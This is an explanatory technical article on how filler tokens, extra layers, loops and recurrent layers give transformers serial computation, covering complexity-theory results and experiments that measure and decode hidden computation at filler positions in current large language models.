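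With ten items in positions 0 to 9, the dots can be numbered from 000 to 999. The three digits of a dot's number give the three positions it checks. Dot 472 fetches the items in positions 4, 7 and 2 and adds them. The answer position only has to compute whether any of the thousand checks succeeded.

Some questions mix "there exists" with "for all". For example, one could ask whether every item belongs to some triple that sums to zero, or in other words, whether for all i there exist j and k that complete the triple. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is no, because 01 belongs to no such triple. The model can resolve the variables one layer at a time, starting from the inside:

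1. Each dot checks its own triple and stores a 1 or a 0.
2. To resolve k, each dot averages over the ten dots with the same i and j. If the average is above 1/20, at least one of the ten stored a 1, so a suitable k exists.
3. To resolve j, each dot does the same with the new results, averaging over the ten dots with the same i and k.
4. To resolve i, the model averages over the ten values of i. The statement holds for all of them if the average is above 19/20.

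This takes one layer per variable in the question. The length of the list affects only the number of dots.

By this count, a question with three variables about a list of 1,000 items needs a billion dots. In practice, the method for 3SUM needs only one dot per pair, because each dot holds two of the variables and attention runs through the third. A question with two variables needs no dots, because each of the question's own positions can hold one variable while attention runs through the other. Pfau and colleagues therefore expect filler to be useful when a question has more than two nested variables.

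Even a problem with three variables can be solved without filler if the question narrows down which items to combine. Sanford and colleagues consider a version of 3SUM in which two of the three items must be next to each other. A list of n items has only n − 1 neighboring pairs, so the items' own positions can hold all the sums, and two layers solve the problem without filler. They suspect that language is mostly like this. Linking a subject, a verb and an object involves three words, but they are usually close together, and a model can link two of them first and then add the third.

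The enumeration needs too many dots when the number of variables grows with the input. Suppose the input lists which pairs of people know each other. Checking whether some three people all know each other takes three variables, and so does checking whether a message can get from Alice to Bob through exactly three intermediaries. But if the message may pass through any number of people, each intermediary adds a variable, and among n people there may be n − 2 intermediaries. The enumeration would then need about nⁿ dots, which is more than polynomial. This version of the problem is graph connectivity, which lies outside TC0 if the standard conjectures hold. The cups problem would also need too many dots, because every shuffle adds another intermediate position to guess.

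### Why filler reaches all of TC0

Pfau and colleagues left open whether transformers with filler can solve every problem in TC0, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that they can.

The proof relies on a 1990 result of Barrington, Immerman and Straubing that describes TC0 in terms of logic instead of circuits. Under a strict uniformity condition, a problem is in TC0 exactly when one can state it as a logical formula about positions in the input, using "and", "or", "not", "there exists", "for all" and "for most pairs i and j". The last phrase does the counting that majority gates do in a circuit.

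Every such formula has a fixed number of variables, k, and a fixed depth of nesting, ℓ. Merrill and Sabharwal append nᵏ filler tokens, one for each assignment of values to the variables, and evaluate the formula from the inside out, using one layer per level of nesting.

| Part of the formula | What each filler position does |
|---|---|
| The value of a variable | Reads it off the position's own number |
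| "The token at position i is a 1" | Fetches the token at position i |
| "And", "or", "not" | Combines its stored results in the feed-forward network |
| "There exists i", "for all i" | Averages over the positions that differ only in i |
| "For most pairs i and j" | Averages over the positions that differ only in i and j, and checks whether the result is above 1/2 |

After ℓ layers, the model has evaluated the whole formula. Since every problem in TC0 has a formula like this, transformers with filler solve all of TC0, and the upper bound shows that they solve nothing else. Earlier attempts at this proof stalled because the usual logic for TC0 includes an operation that looks up a particular bit of a number, which is awkward for a transformer. The version of the logic with "for most pairs" doesn't need that operation.

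"All of TC0" refers to transformers of every fixed depth taken together. A formula with 30 levels of nesting takes 30 layers in this construction, so the theorem doesn't show that a four-layer model can solve it, however many dots it is given.

London and Kanade reach the same class more directly, by having each filler token represent a gate or a wire in a circuit. The position encodings specify how the gates and wires connect. Two transformer layers simulate each layer of the circuit. The first copies each gate's value to its outgoing wires, and the second adds up the values on the wires entering each gate and applies the gate's threshold. This construction covers TC0 with logarithmic precision and AC0 with constant precision.

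### Is 3SUM really out of reach without filler?

London and Kanade prove that filler tokens let transformers with constant precision solve some problems that they can't solve without filler. For some fixed exponent c, an AC0 circuit with at most about nᶜ gates can imitate any such transformer that runs without filler. But whatever the value of c, AC0 contains problems that need more gates than that, so these transformers can't solve them without filler. With enough filler tokens, they can, by using one token for each gate.

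The proof allows the model's parameters for each input length to be unrelated to those for other lengths. If one simple procedure has to construct the parameters for every length, London and Kanade can prove a gap only between transformers with the same fixed number of layers, and only if the one with filler may use more than polynomially many tokens. For example, it could use 2 to the power of (log₂ n)² tokens for an input of length n, which is about 10³⁰ tokens when n is 1,000.

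They couldn't prove any gap for logarithmic precision, the more realistic assumption for large models. A threshold circuit that simulates attention between all pairs of positions needs at least n² wires, and the best known lower bounds for such circuits are barely above n. These bounds are therefore too weak to show that any problem in TC0, including 3SUM, requires filler.

Sanford and colleagues have a theorem about 3SUM itself, but it covers only transformers with one layer. Their version, Match3, uses whole numbers modulo M, where M is larger than the length of the list, and the model must output for each item whether it belongs to a triple that sums to zero. Two people, Alice and Bob, could use Match3 to find out whether their secret sets of numbers overlap. They write a list together, starting with 0. For each candidate number i, Alice adds i to her half of the list if it is in her set,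 and Bob adds −i to his half if it is in his. Whoever doesn't have i adds a 1 as a dummy. The first item, 0, then belongs to such a triple exactly when some number is in both sets.

If a one-layer transformer could solve this, Alice and Bob could run it together. The output at the first position is a weighted average over the list, so each can compute the partial sums for one half and send them to the other person. The number of bits they exchange is roughly the number of attention heads times the vector length times the precision. But comparing two sets takes about one bit per candidate number, so at least one of these three quantities has to grow with the list.

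In *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) extend the result to infinite precision, but only for one layer. They also design a form of attention that operates on three tokens at a time and can solve the problem in one layer. The argument about Alice and Bob fails with a second ordinary layer, since Sanford and colleagues note that two layers can solve these particular lists.

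For deeper transformers, Sanford and colleagues conjecture that the model's size must still grow as some power of the list's length. Their argument is heuristic. To find a triple hidden in a random list, some position must combine information about two of the triple's members, and which two can't be known in advance. Each position can take in only a limited amount of information, so in a long enough list, probably no position combines information about two members of the triple.

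Even if the conjecture is true, it can't explain the experiment. Pfau and colleagues point out that, by this kind of estimate, a transformer with 10 million parameters could handle lists of up to 10,000 items. Their model had 34 million parameters but failed on lists of 12 items. They attribute the difference to limits on what a model can learn through training, which the estimate doesn't account for.

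For items with three digits, a wide enough transformer doesn't need filler, however long the list is. There are only 1,000 possible items, so the answer position can use attention to work out which of them occur in the list and whether any occurs more than once. A very large feed-forward network could then check all of the roughly 167,000 combinations of three items that sum to zero. The model would have to be far wider than the one in the experiment, but its size would not depend on the length of the list. This shortcut doesn't work for Match3 because the range of numbers there grows with the list.

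The claim that 3SUM needs filler is therefore an experimental finding about small models with four layers. It is good experimental evidence, because the same model succeeded on short lists without filler and had five times as much training on the long ones. But it doesn't show that a model with dozens of layers would fail at length 12 without filler. Pfau and colleagues doubt that adding digits is complex enough for large models to need filler.

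### The refuted 3SUM hypothesis

3SUM is also the subject of a well-known hypothesis in computer science, which held that no algorithm can decide whether three of n whole numbers sum to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved it with an algorithm that takes on the order of n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm and also verified the paper's main results with the proof checker Lean. Within weeks, Majdoddin (2026) had lowered the exponent to 1.9945 in *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions*.

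The new algorithm shows that 3SUM is easier than people thought, but this doesn't weaken the case for filler. The hypothesis was about total running time on a computer that performs one operation after another, while filler depends on how many operations have to wait for others. 3SUM was already easy in that respect. No check of a triple depends on another, so a circuit can check them all in parallel at constant depth. This takes about n³/6 checks, far more work than the new algorithm, but a transformer with enough filler tokens can do them in parallel.

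The 3SUM hypothesis also didn't imply that a transformer needs filler tokens for 3SUM. It ruled out only methods that take substantially fewer than n² steps, and a single attention layer already makes about n² comparisons without filler tokens. Sanford and colleagues don't use the hypothesis in their theorem or their conjecture.

The saving is also tiny for any list of realistic length. Ignoring constant factors, going from n² to n¹·⁹⁹⁹² steps saves about 1% of them for a list of a million numbers. Halving the number of steps would take a list of around 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

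A faster algorithm can be less suitable for filler tokens. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to solve 3SUM in fewer than n² steps. The method turns each number into a string of bits and fills in a table one bit position at a time, with each round using the results of the last. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length of the list. As written, the algorithm saves work by adding serial depth, which dots can't provide. The slower method of giving each pair its own dot always fits into three layers.

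## Other ways to get serial depth: more layers, loops and recurrence

Written steps let a fixed transformer compose long lists of shuffles because each result becomes input for the next step. A model can also get serial depth by having more layers, running the same layers repeatedly, or passing a state from token to token. These methods need no text between the question and the answer, but each has its own drawbacks.

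### More layers

Six rounds of merging neighboring shuffles in pairs, as in the balanced tree described earlier, reduce a list of 64 shuffles to a single shuffle. A model with enough layers for six rounds can answer without writing any intermediate tokens.

A decoder can do the merging by looking back a fixed distance in each round. In the first round, each position merges its own shuffle with the one just before it. In the second, it merges that result with the result from two positions back, so it now covers four shuffles. The distance keeps doubling (4, 8, 16, 32), and after the sixth round position 64 holds the net effect of the whole list.

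*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that this kind of shortcut exists for every finite automaton, with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for an input of n symbols. By this formula, a 32-layer model can handle 64 shuffles, which take 29 layers, and an 80-layer model can handle 262,144. The paper gives 107 and about 440,000 instead because it leaves out the rounding. A deep model therefore has enough layers to compose fairly long lists without written steps, although the theorem doesn't show that training will find the method.

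To see what training does find, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million lists of shuffles from A5, then measured the longest list on which each model was still at least 95% accurate. With vectors of length 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the best models roughly followed this line:

layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8

Each doubling of the list therefore required about five more layers, and a list of 64 took about 13, fewer than half as many as in the proof. In models with six layers, doubling the length of the vectors let the model handle only about seven more shuffles. If that trend continued, 64 shuffles would require vectors of length 26,000, and 128 would require a length of about 12 million. The researchers tested only four vector lengths, none above 1,024, so these figures are very rough, but they show that adding layers helps far more than lengthening the vectors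 on this problem.

The line also depends on how the models are trained. It predicts about 31 shuffles for eight layers, but the eight-layer models that He and colleagues trained could follow about 110. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, models had to give the arrangement after each of 100 shuffles. With five objects, the best of 20 runs got 51.8% of positions right with 8 layers and 99.3% with 13. With four objects, models also needed 13 layers to pass 99%, even though a constant-depth method exists for that case. We therefore can't tell whether a problem is in TC0 from the number of layers a trained model needs.

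The main drawback of extra layers is that designers must choose their number in advance, and every token then passes through all of them, however easy the question. The shortcuts that models learn are also brittle. On parity and bracket matching, accuracy fell sharply once inputs were longer than those in training, while a recurrent network's accuracy stayed perfect.

### Loops for depth, filler for room

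A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, so its depth can grow with the question while its number of parameters stays the same. For finite automata, Merrill and Sabharwal repeat a block of 8 layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and finish with 9 more. A list of 64 shuffles takes 57 layers this way, compared with 29 separate layers, because the shared block has to work out in every round which positions to merge, while separate layers can have this built in.

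Six loops do much more than six written tokens because a loop can pass on a result at every position, while a written token passes on only one choice from the vocabulary. This is why log n loops are enough to solve the cups problem, while a transformer that writes only about log n chain-of-thought tokens stays in TC0.

Some problems need loops and filler together. An example is the earlier question of whether a message can get from Alice to Bob through any number of acquaintances, with the input now a table of which pairs among 100 people know each other. Giving each possible route its own dot would take far too many dots. Merrill and Sabharwal instead double the length of the routes in each loop:

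1. At the start, the model knows which pairs can reach each other in one step.
2. One dot for each triple of people (i, k, j) checks whether i can reach k and k can reach j.
3. The table entry for each pair (i, j) checks whether any of its 100 dots succeeded. If so, i can reach j in at most two steps.
4. The next loop repeats this with the new results and covers routes of up to four steps, then eight, and so on.

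Seven loops cover routes of up to 128 steps, and no route among 100 people needs more than 99. Each loop takes two layers, and the model has 32 layers in total, including those for setting up and reading off the answer. It also needs a million (100³) dots to check all the triples at once, because the table's 10,000 entries don't provide enough room. The loops let the model use one round's results in the next.

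Merrill and Sabharwal generalize this in their paper on padding. With a polynomial number of filler tokens and about log n loops, transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC1. TC1 is defined like TC0, except that circuit depth may grow in proportion to log n. It contains NC1, because threshold gates can do everything that two-input gates can. In the proof, the model uses the filler tokens to write out a circuit for the problem, then evaluates the circuit over the loops.

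Allowing (log n)² loops gives a larger class, TC2, and higher powers of log n give larger classes still. Together these classes make up NC, the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with a depth of some fixed power of log n. If NC differs from P, as most theorists believe, a model with this many loops can't evaluate arbitrary circuits, which a long enough chain of thought can do. But the looped model finishes much sooner. For an input of a million tokens, (log n)² is only about 400 loops.

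### What trained loops do

In practice, looped models may work through shuffles one at a time instead of merging them in pairs. In *PAR*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) split the 24 layers of a small Qwen model into three blocks of eight and ran the middle block once per swap. They trained the output after each loop to match the order of the cups after the same number of swaps. The model trained on lists of at most 32 swaps, but on lists of 512 it still got all five cups right 95.5% of the time, averaged over six runs. It worked through each of these longer lists in its vectors, much as a chain of thought does in text, and this took 512 loops, or 4,096 layers in a row. Merging in pairs would have taken nine rounds.

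The same Qwen model, when trained to write out the arrangement of the cups after every shuffle, was perfect at the lengths it had trained on. At 256 and 512 shuffles its accuracy was 0.8%, the rate expected from guessing among 120 arrangements. In theory a chain of thought can go on for any length, so this was a failure of training. A model with extra layers didn't generalize to longer sequences either. In a test where models trained on up to 16 shuffles and had to locate a single item, a version with 48 separate layers scored 39% at 32 shuffles and 14% at 64, where chance was 20%.

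Getting loops to work at these lengths took some care. When Wang and colleagues stopped rescaling the vectors to a constant size after each loop, the model could handle only about twice its training length instead of 16 times. Rewarding only the final answer limited it to eight times its training length at best. Running a few loops too many ruined a correct answer, so the model had to learn when to stop. With larger Qwen models, some training runs succeeded completely at 16 times the training length and others failed.

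Researchers have located the running state inside looped models. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained small looped models to follow a chain of links from one entity to the next. One design kept the current entity at the answer position and moved its attention one link further with each loop. Another passed the entity along the sequence of links. In the first design, the logit lens recovered the current entity with perfect accuracy, even on chains somewhat longer than those in training. When they replaced this state with one from a different example, the model continued from that example's entity, which shows that it was using the state.

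The states became unreliable on much longer chains, and the models rarely corrected their errors. Liang and colleagues also found that models could reach correct answers by shortcuts, without representing every intermediate state. Decoding the states is therefore not a dependable replacement for a written chain.

Loops can also shorten a chain of thought without removing it. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a model that does L steps in its loops for each token it writes. In the earlier example with six shuffles, a model with L = 3 would write only EBDCA and CEADB, the rows after the third and sixth shuffles. But ordinary training on text gives no feedback about the hidden steps. Skipping steps can be hard to learn even when the model has enough depth, as He and colleagues found with models that wrote only every second result.

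### Passing a state from token to token

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, at each token. The state can represent the current row of cups, so one layer is enough for a list of any length.

In the grid of positions and layers, a recurrent layer passes information sideways along its own row, which attention can't do. In an RNN, each filler dot triggers another update that starts from the result of the previous one, so even meaningless tokens can add serial steps.

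The cost is in training. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, but an RNN has to finish each update before it starts the next. Linear RNNs, which include state-space models, avoid this by restricting the update to the form

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where h is the state, x is the input, and A and B are matrices. Two updates of this form combine into a single one, just as two shuffles do. The hardware can therefore merge them in pairs and process n tokens in about log n rounds.

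This form alone doesn't guarantee that a model can compose shuffles. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, trace the failure of two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, to the matrix A. S4 uses the same A for every token, so an instruction can add something to the state but can't determine how the state is rearranged. In Mamba, A depends on the token but is diagonal, so it only multiplies each number in the state by a factor, and the product of these factors is the same in any order. Both designs stay within TC0.

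If A depends on the token and can mix the numbers in the state, one layer is enough. Each shuffle of five cups becomes a matrix that rearranges five numbers, and multiplying the matrices composes the shuffles. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a state of n − 1 numbers is enough for n objects. For example, if the five numbers always add to zero, the fifth can be computed from the other four.

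Experiments on A5 agree with this. An RNN and a linear model with such matrices learned the task with one layer at every length that Merrill and colleagues tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer lists. But these three also needed more layers for a solvable group whose composition problem is in TC0, so the TC0 limit alone can't explain the result. Merrill and colleagues also warn that multiplying many full matrices could make training unstable, and they leave open whether the design would work in large language models.

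### Recurrent layers in large models

Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent layer that several recent language models use, can compose shuffles only with a small change to its formula. Suppose two places in the state hold 3 and 7. The original update can remove the difference between them, which leaves 5 and 5, and the state no longer records which number was where. Subtracting twice as much swaps them, giving 7 and 3. This change gives the update matrix a negative eigenvalue, which reverses the sign of the difference.

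*Olmo Hybrid* tests this on short programs that swap the values of five variables. A linear RNN with the change was nearly perfect at every length tested, while one without it got 22% at 128 swaps, about as good as guessing. The paper lists Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 as models that use Gated DeltaNet without this change, so having recurrent layers doesn't necessarily make a model good at tracking swaps.

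A recurrent layer's state has a fixed size, so it can't hold everything in a long text. When the linear RNN had to look up one bit in a list of 128, it was right only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Attention does this easily because it can go back to the original token. Hybrid models therefore mix both kinds of layer, and the 7-billion-parameter model in *Olmo Hybrid* has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. It trained about as fast as a comparable transformer and reached the same score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after training on 49% fewer tokens. The researchers argue from theory that greater expressive power could explain such savings, but the comparison doesn't show that tracking state was the cause.

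Filler can do more in a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers than in a pure transformer. *Olmo Hybrid* proves that hybrids with a polynomial number of filler tokens can solve every problem in NC1. The proof uses Barrington's theorem to turn each problem into a list of permutations of five items. The attention layers write this list across the filler tokens, and the recurrent layers compose the permutations in order. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with the same filler tokens can write the list but can't always compose it. The limit on filler in transformers therefore doesn't apply to hybrids whose recurrent layers can compose permutations.

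### Latent thoughts

A model can also keep the feedback of a chain of thought without producing tokens. With continuous latent thoughts, the vector at the top of the last column becomes the next input. Coconut, which Wang and colleagues contrast with their own method, uses written chains of thought to train models to do this.

Each latent thought resets the depth as a written token does, but it can carry thousands of times as many bits. In principle, it could hold several possible next steps at once.

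Latent thoughts don't save serial time per step, since each one still has to wait for the one before. They may also be less stable over long chains. Choosing a token discards small errors in the vector, because a slightly wrong vector usually still produces the right token. A vector fed straight back into the model keeps its errors. Wang and colleagues had trouble with vectors drifting in their loops, which suggests that such errors can build up. Latent thoughts also leave no text for a person to check.

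The table compares these methods for a list of n shuffles of five cups. A round is one merge or update that can't start until the previous one finishes.

| Method | Where the serial state lives | Rounds for n shuffles | Runs in parallel? | Can a person read the steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler in a fixed transformer | In the layers of a single pass | Too few for long lists, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | Yes | No |
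| More layers | In vectors passed up from layer to layer | About log₂ n | Yes, within each layer | No |
| Loops | In vectors passed from loop to loop | About log₂ n at best; n in Wang and colleagues' model | Yes, within each loop | No, though researchers have decoded some |
| Ordinary RNN | In a hidden state passed from token to token | n | No | No |
| Linear RNN with suitable matrices | In a hidden state passed from token to token | About log₂ n when merged in pairs | Yes | No |
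| Continuous latent thoughts | In vectors fed back as input | About n, at one shuffle per thought | No | No |
| Chain of thought | In written tokens | About n, at one shuffle per step | No | Usually |

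## What filler tokens do in current large language models

Several recent large language models answer more accurately with filler, although nobody trained them to use it.

### From no effect to a few points

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. Filler made of periods raised accuracy on none of them and lowered it slightly on some. The tasks left little room for improvement, though. A real chain of thought added less than 5 percentage points on every task except AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where it added 15.

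GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler tokens. GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, repeated the test on 17 models, many of them much newer. He used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests, and a set of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Each prompt contained ten example problems with their answers, then the new problem, then the word "Filler" and the numbers from 1 up to some limit. For Anthropic's models, he also started the reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning.

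| Filler counts up to | Claude Opus 4.5, competition | Claude Opus 4.5, arithmetic | GPT-4.1, competition | GPT-4.1, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45.2% | 46.8% | 20.2% | 15.8% |
| 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% | 20.5% | 16.0% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% | 21.7% | 14.3% |
| 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% | 20.8% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% | 20.9% | 11.0% |

On the competition problems, counting to 300 gave Opus 4.5 about 53 more correct answers. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance, since both conditions used the same problems. Most of it came from the first 30 numbers, and very long filler often brought accuracy back down. The filler's content made little difference, as rows of dots and 300 words of "Lorem ipsum" worked about as well as counting.

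Results for other models varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost 14 points on arithmetic. Gemini 3 Pro gained 7 points on the competition problems, but filler cut its accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 32%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 did not measurably improve on either set.

Greenblatt also tried repeating the problem instead of adding filler. Five copies raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems to 51.2%, nearly the same as counting to 300 did. Weaker models gained more from repeats than from filler. Qwen3-235B, for instance, rose from 31.6% to 35.8% with repeats but only to 32.7% with filler.

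Repeating the question gets around one-way attention, because every part of the second copy can use the whole of the first, though a second copy isn't strictly filler. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested this in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. On one task, which gives a list of 50 names and then asks for the 25th, repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21% to 97%. Across seven models, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly worsened them.

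They also padded the prompts with periods to the same length, and this didn't help. Their result agrees with Greenblatt's more than it seems, because they tested older models in early 2025. Greenblatt tested some of the same models and found no significant uplift from filler in GPT-4o or Claude 3 Haiku and only a small one in DeepSeek V3.

### Seventeen kinds of filler

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda tested 13 models on three tasks, with 1,000 problems per task. They compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, digits of pi, animal names, US states and the word "pause" repeated. For each kind, they used the same sequence on every problem. The largest gains were about 13 percentage points.

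| Task | Qwen3-235B | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the variables in a piece of code | Every kind of filler helped | Almost always right without filler |
| Multiplying two four-digit numbers | Some kinds helped and others hurt | 71.8% → 81.8% with counting |
| Nested arithmetic with 5 to 7 operations | No kind helped | 45.8% → 57.0% with counting |

Filler can help with nested arithmetic, since Opus 4.5 gained 11 points on it. Filler's failure to help Qwen on the same problems therefore doesn't show that the task is too serial. Qwen got only about 11% of them right to begin with, and none of the four other models that started below 20% gained more than 1.5 points. A model probably has to be able to do most of a calculation already before filler can help it finish. Starting accuracy doesn't explain all the differences, however, since DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5% and gained nothing,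 while Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 31.5% and gained almost 9 points.

Claude Opus 4.6's gain on nested arithmetic, from 61.7% to 91.7%, looks much larger than the other gains, but it isn't good evidence about filler. The researchers couldn't start the model's reply with "Answer:", and in about 90% of its outputs it wrote out reasoning when it was supposed to produce filler. They discarded those outputs, which may have left mostly the easier problems. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve, since it scored 99.8% on arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication without filler, although the same problem may affect its scores.

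The best kind of filler depended on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. Counting helped Opus 4.5 most but did not help Qwen3-235B with multiplication when the prompt contained ten examples. Random tokens helped Opus 4.5 with arithmetic but not with multiplication. The kinds of filler that most hurt Qwen's multiplication when the prompt had no examples helped it most when the prompt had five or ten. These reversals would be hard to explain if filler provided only extra positions.

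Filler sometimes changes the format of a model's output. Given ten examples, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplications right, but using animal names, fruits or colors as filler reduced this to almost zero. With this filler, the model produced long outputs instead of short answers. A small change in accuracy might also come partly from a change in format.

Baherwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning to choose its own filler, rewarding only correct products. Its multiplication accuracy without examples or filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But on 10,000 test problems with examples, the trained model scored 73.6% with random numbers as filler and 73.2% with none, not a significant difference. They also found that filler can help Opus 4.5 apply a hidden rule to an answer it hasn't yet written.

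Filler tokens can also help smaller models. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The smallest gained the most, up to 12.4 points. They suggest that extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity. However, the weaker models Greenblatt tested gained little or nothing, so the two studies together don't show a simple relation between model size and improvement.

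In these experiments, filler helped when it came just before the word "Answer:" but hurt when it came after, because a model that has just read a long row of dots tends to predict another dot. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy usually fell to between 20% and 30%, about the same as guessing among four options.

### Following a calculation through the filler

A gain in accuracy doesn't show what a model computes at the filler positions. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks examined the internals of the large open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using tasks whose intermediate results they knew.

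| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Find a letter in a recalled name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

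In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the question received at most 15.8% of the attention from the answer position, at layer 40. Most of the rest went to the instructions and the worked examples. With filler, the question's share at that layer fell to 3–4%, while the dots received 13% when there were 10 of them and 18% when there were 100. The dots in turn attended to the question and to earlier dots. Much of the information from the question therefore reached the answer through the filler.

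The logit lens revealed some of this information. When the model had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number appeared mainly at the first few dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers still appeared but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

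Finding a number at a dot doesn't prove that the model uses it there. Brauer and colleagues tested whether it does by swapping stored activations between questions. At every position and layer, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, that later positions read through attention. The researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran one question but replaced the keys and values at its filler positions with those from the other.

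Suppose the first question adds 93 to Mozart's age at death, 35, and the second adds 93 to the atomic number of tungsten, 74. If the answer depends on what the model has stored at the dots, the swap should move the answer from 128 towards 167. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The swap probably didn't work more often because the answer position can still attend directly to the original question.

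The effect also depended on which dots were swapped. For questions that added two facts, swapping only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read produced 93% of the effect of swapping the whole filler region. Swapping the other 41 positions had little effect. This is good evidence that the model stores particular results at particular dots and uses them later.

Brauer and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden intermediate results without being told what to look for. They applied the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the layers and subtracted the average over many questions to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question. They summed each token's scores across positions and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to a second language model, which guessed the intermediate results. Its top two guesses included the right values 82–94% of the time,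 depending on the task and the model. Without the second model, the two highest-scoring tokens included the right values 35–85% of the time.

The higher figures partly reflect clues other than the numbers. When the researchers replaced both numbers in DeepSeek V3's list with random ones, the second model still identified both correctly 39% of the time, presumably because the list also contained words such as element names. The chain of equations has no such clues, since its variables have meaningless names. In that task, the method found the middle value in 82% of cases with or without the second model's help. All these figures cover only questions the model answered correctly.

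### Extra computation, prompt effects and changed attention

Filler might work by changing how a model processes the task. A prompt that mentions "extra space to process the problem" could make a model respond more carefully, just as other wording changes affect accuracy. Greenblatt tested this by giving Opus 4.5 the competition problems with different instructions.

| Instructions | Filler present? | Accuracy |
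|---|---|---|
| No mention of filler | No | 45.2% |
| Filler will give extra space to process the problem | Yes | 51.1% |
| No mention of filler | Yes | 50.4% |
| The numbers are distractors | Yes | 51.1% |
| Filler will give extra space to process the problem | No | 45.8% |

Opus 4.5 kept almost all of the uplift when the prompt included filler without explaining it, and gained almost nothing when the prompt promised filler but didn't include it, so the wording of the instructions doesn't explain the uplift. Baherwani and colleagues found that repeating "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Putting the same filler before the question raised accuracy by 1.6 points on multiplication and lowered it by 1.6 on arithmetic. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 also gained only when the filler came after the question. This suggests that the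 uplift doesn't come from strange text putting the model into a different mode, because the filler should then also help before the question.

This is what the extra-computation account predicts, since filler before the question can't take in anything from it.

Some models do improve, however, when meaningless text comes before the question, and this needs another explanation. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put long rows of slashes and similar symbols before the question in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*. All six of their models improved on two sets of competition problems, though often only slightly. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, a high-school contest with 30 problems, where a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters went from 17.6% to 22.8%, or between one and two more problems solved.

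Shi and colleagues traced the effect to attention in the first layer. Attention weights add up to 1, so the symbols take a little weight away from the words of the question. Because the symbols are all alike, they also shift the vectors at those words in roughly the same direction. After this shift, fewer activations in the feed-forward network are close to zero. They got similar gains by moving near-zero activations away from zero directly, without adding any tokens. Meaningless text can therefore help these models without giving them more computation to use on the problem.

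This mechanism can't explain most of the other results. Filler after a question can't change the vectors at the question's positions, because those positions can't attend to it. Filler in a prompt's worked examples could change those vectors, but so could filler in front of the question, which had almost no effect on Opus 4.5. Filler could still change attention at the answer position, and the test with filler in front of the question doesn't rule that out.

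Baherwani and colleagues tested this possibility more directly. They gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without worked examples and prevented the filler positions from attending to anything before them. The filler positions then had no access to the question, so they couldn't contribute to the calculation.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Counting as filler | 60.9% |
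| Counting as filler, with no access to earlier text | 60.7% |

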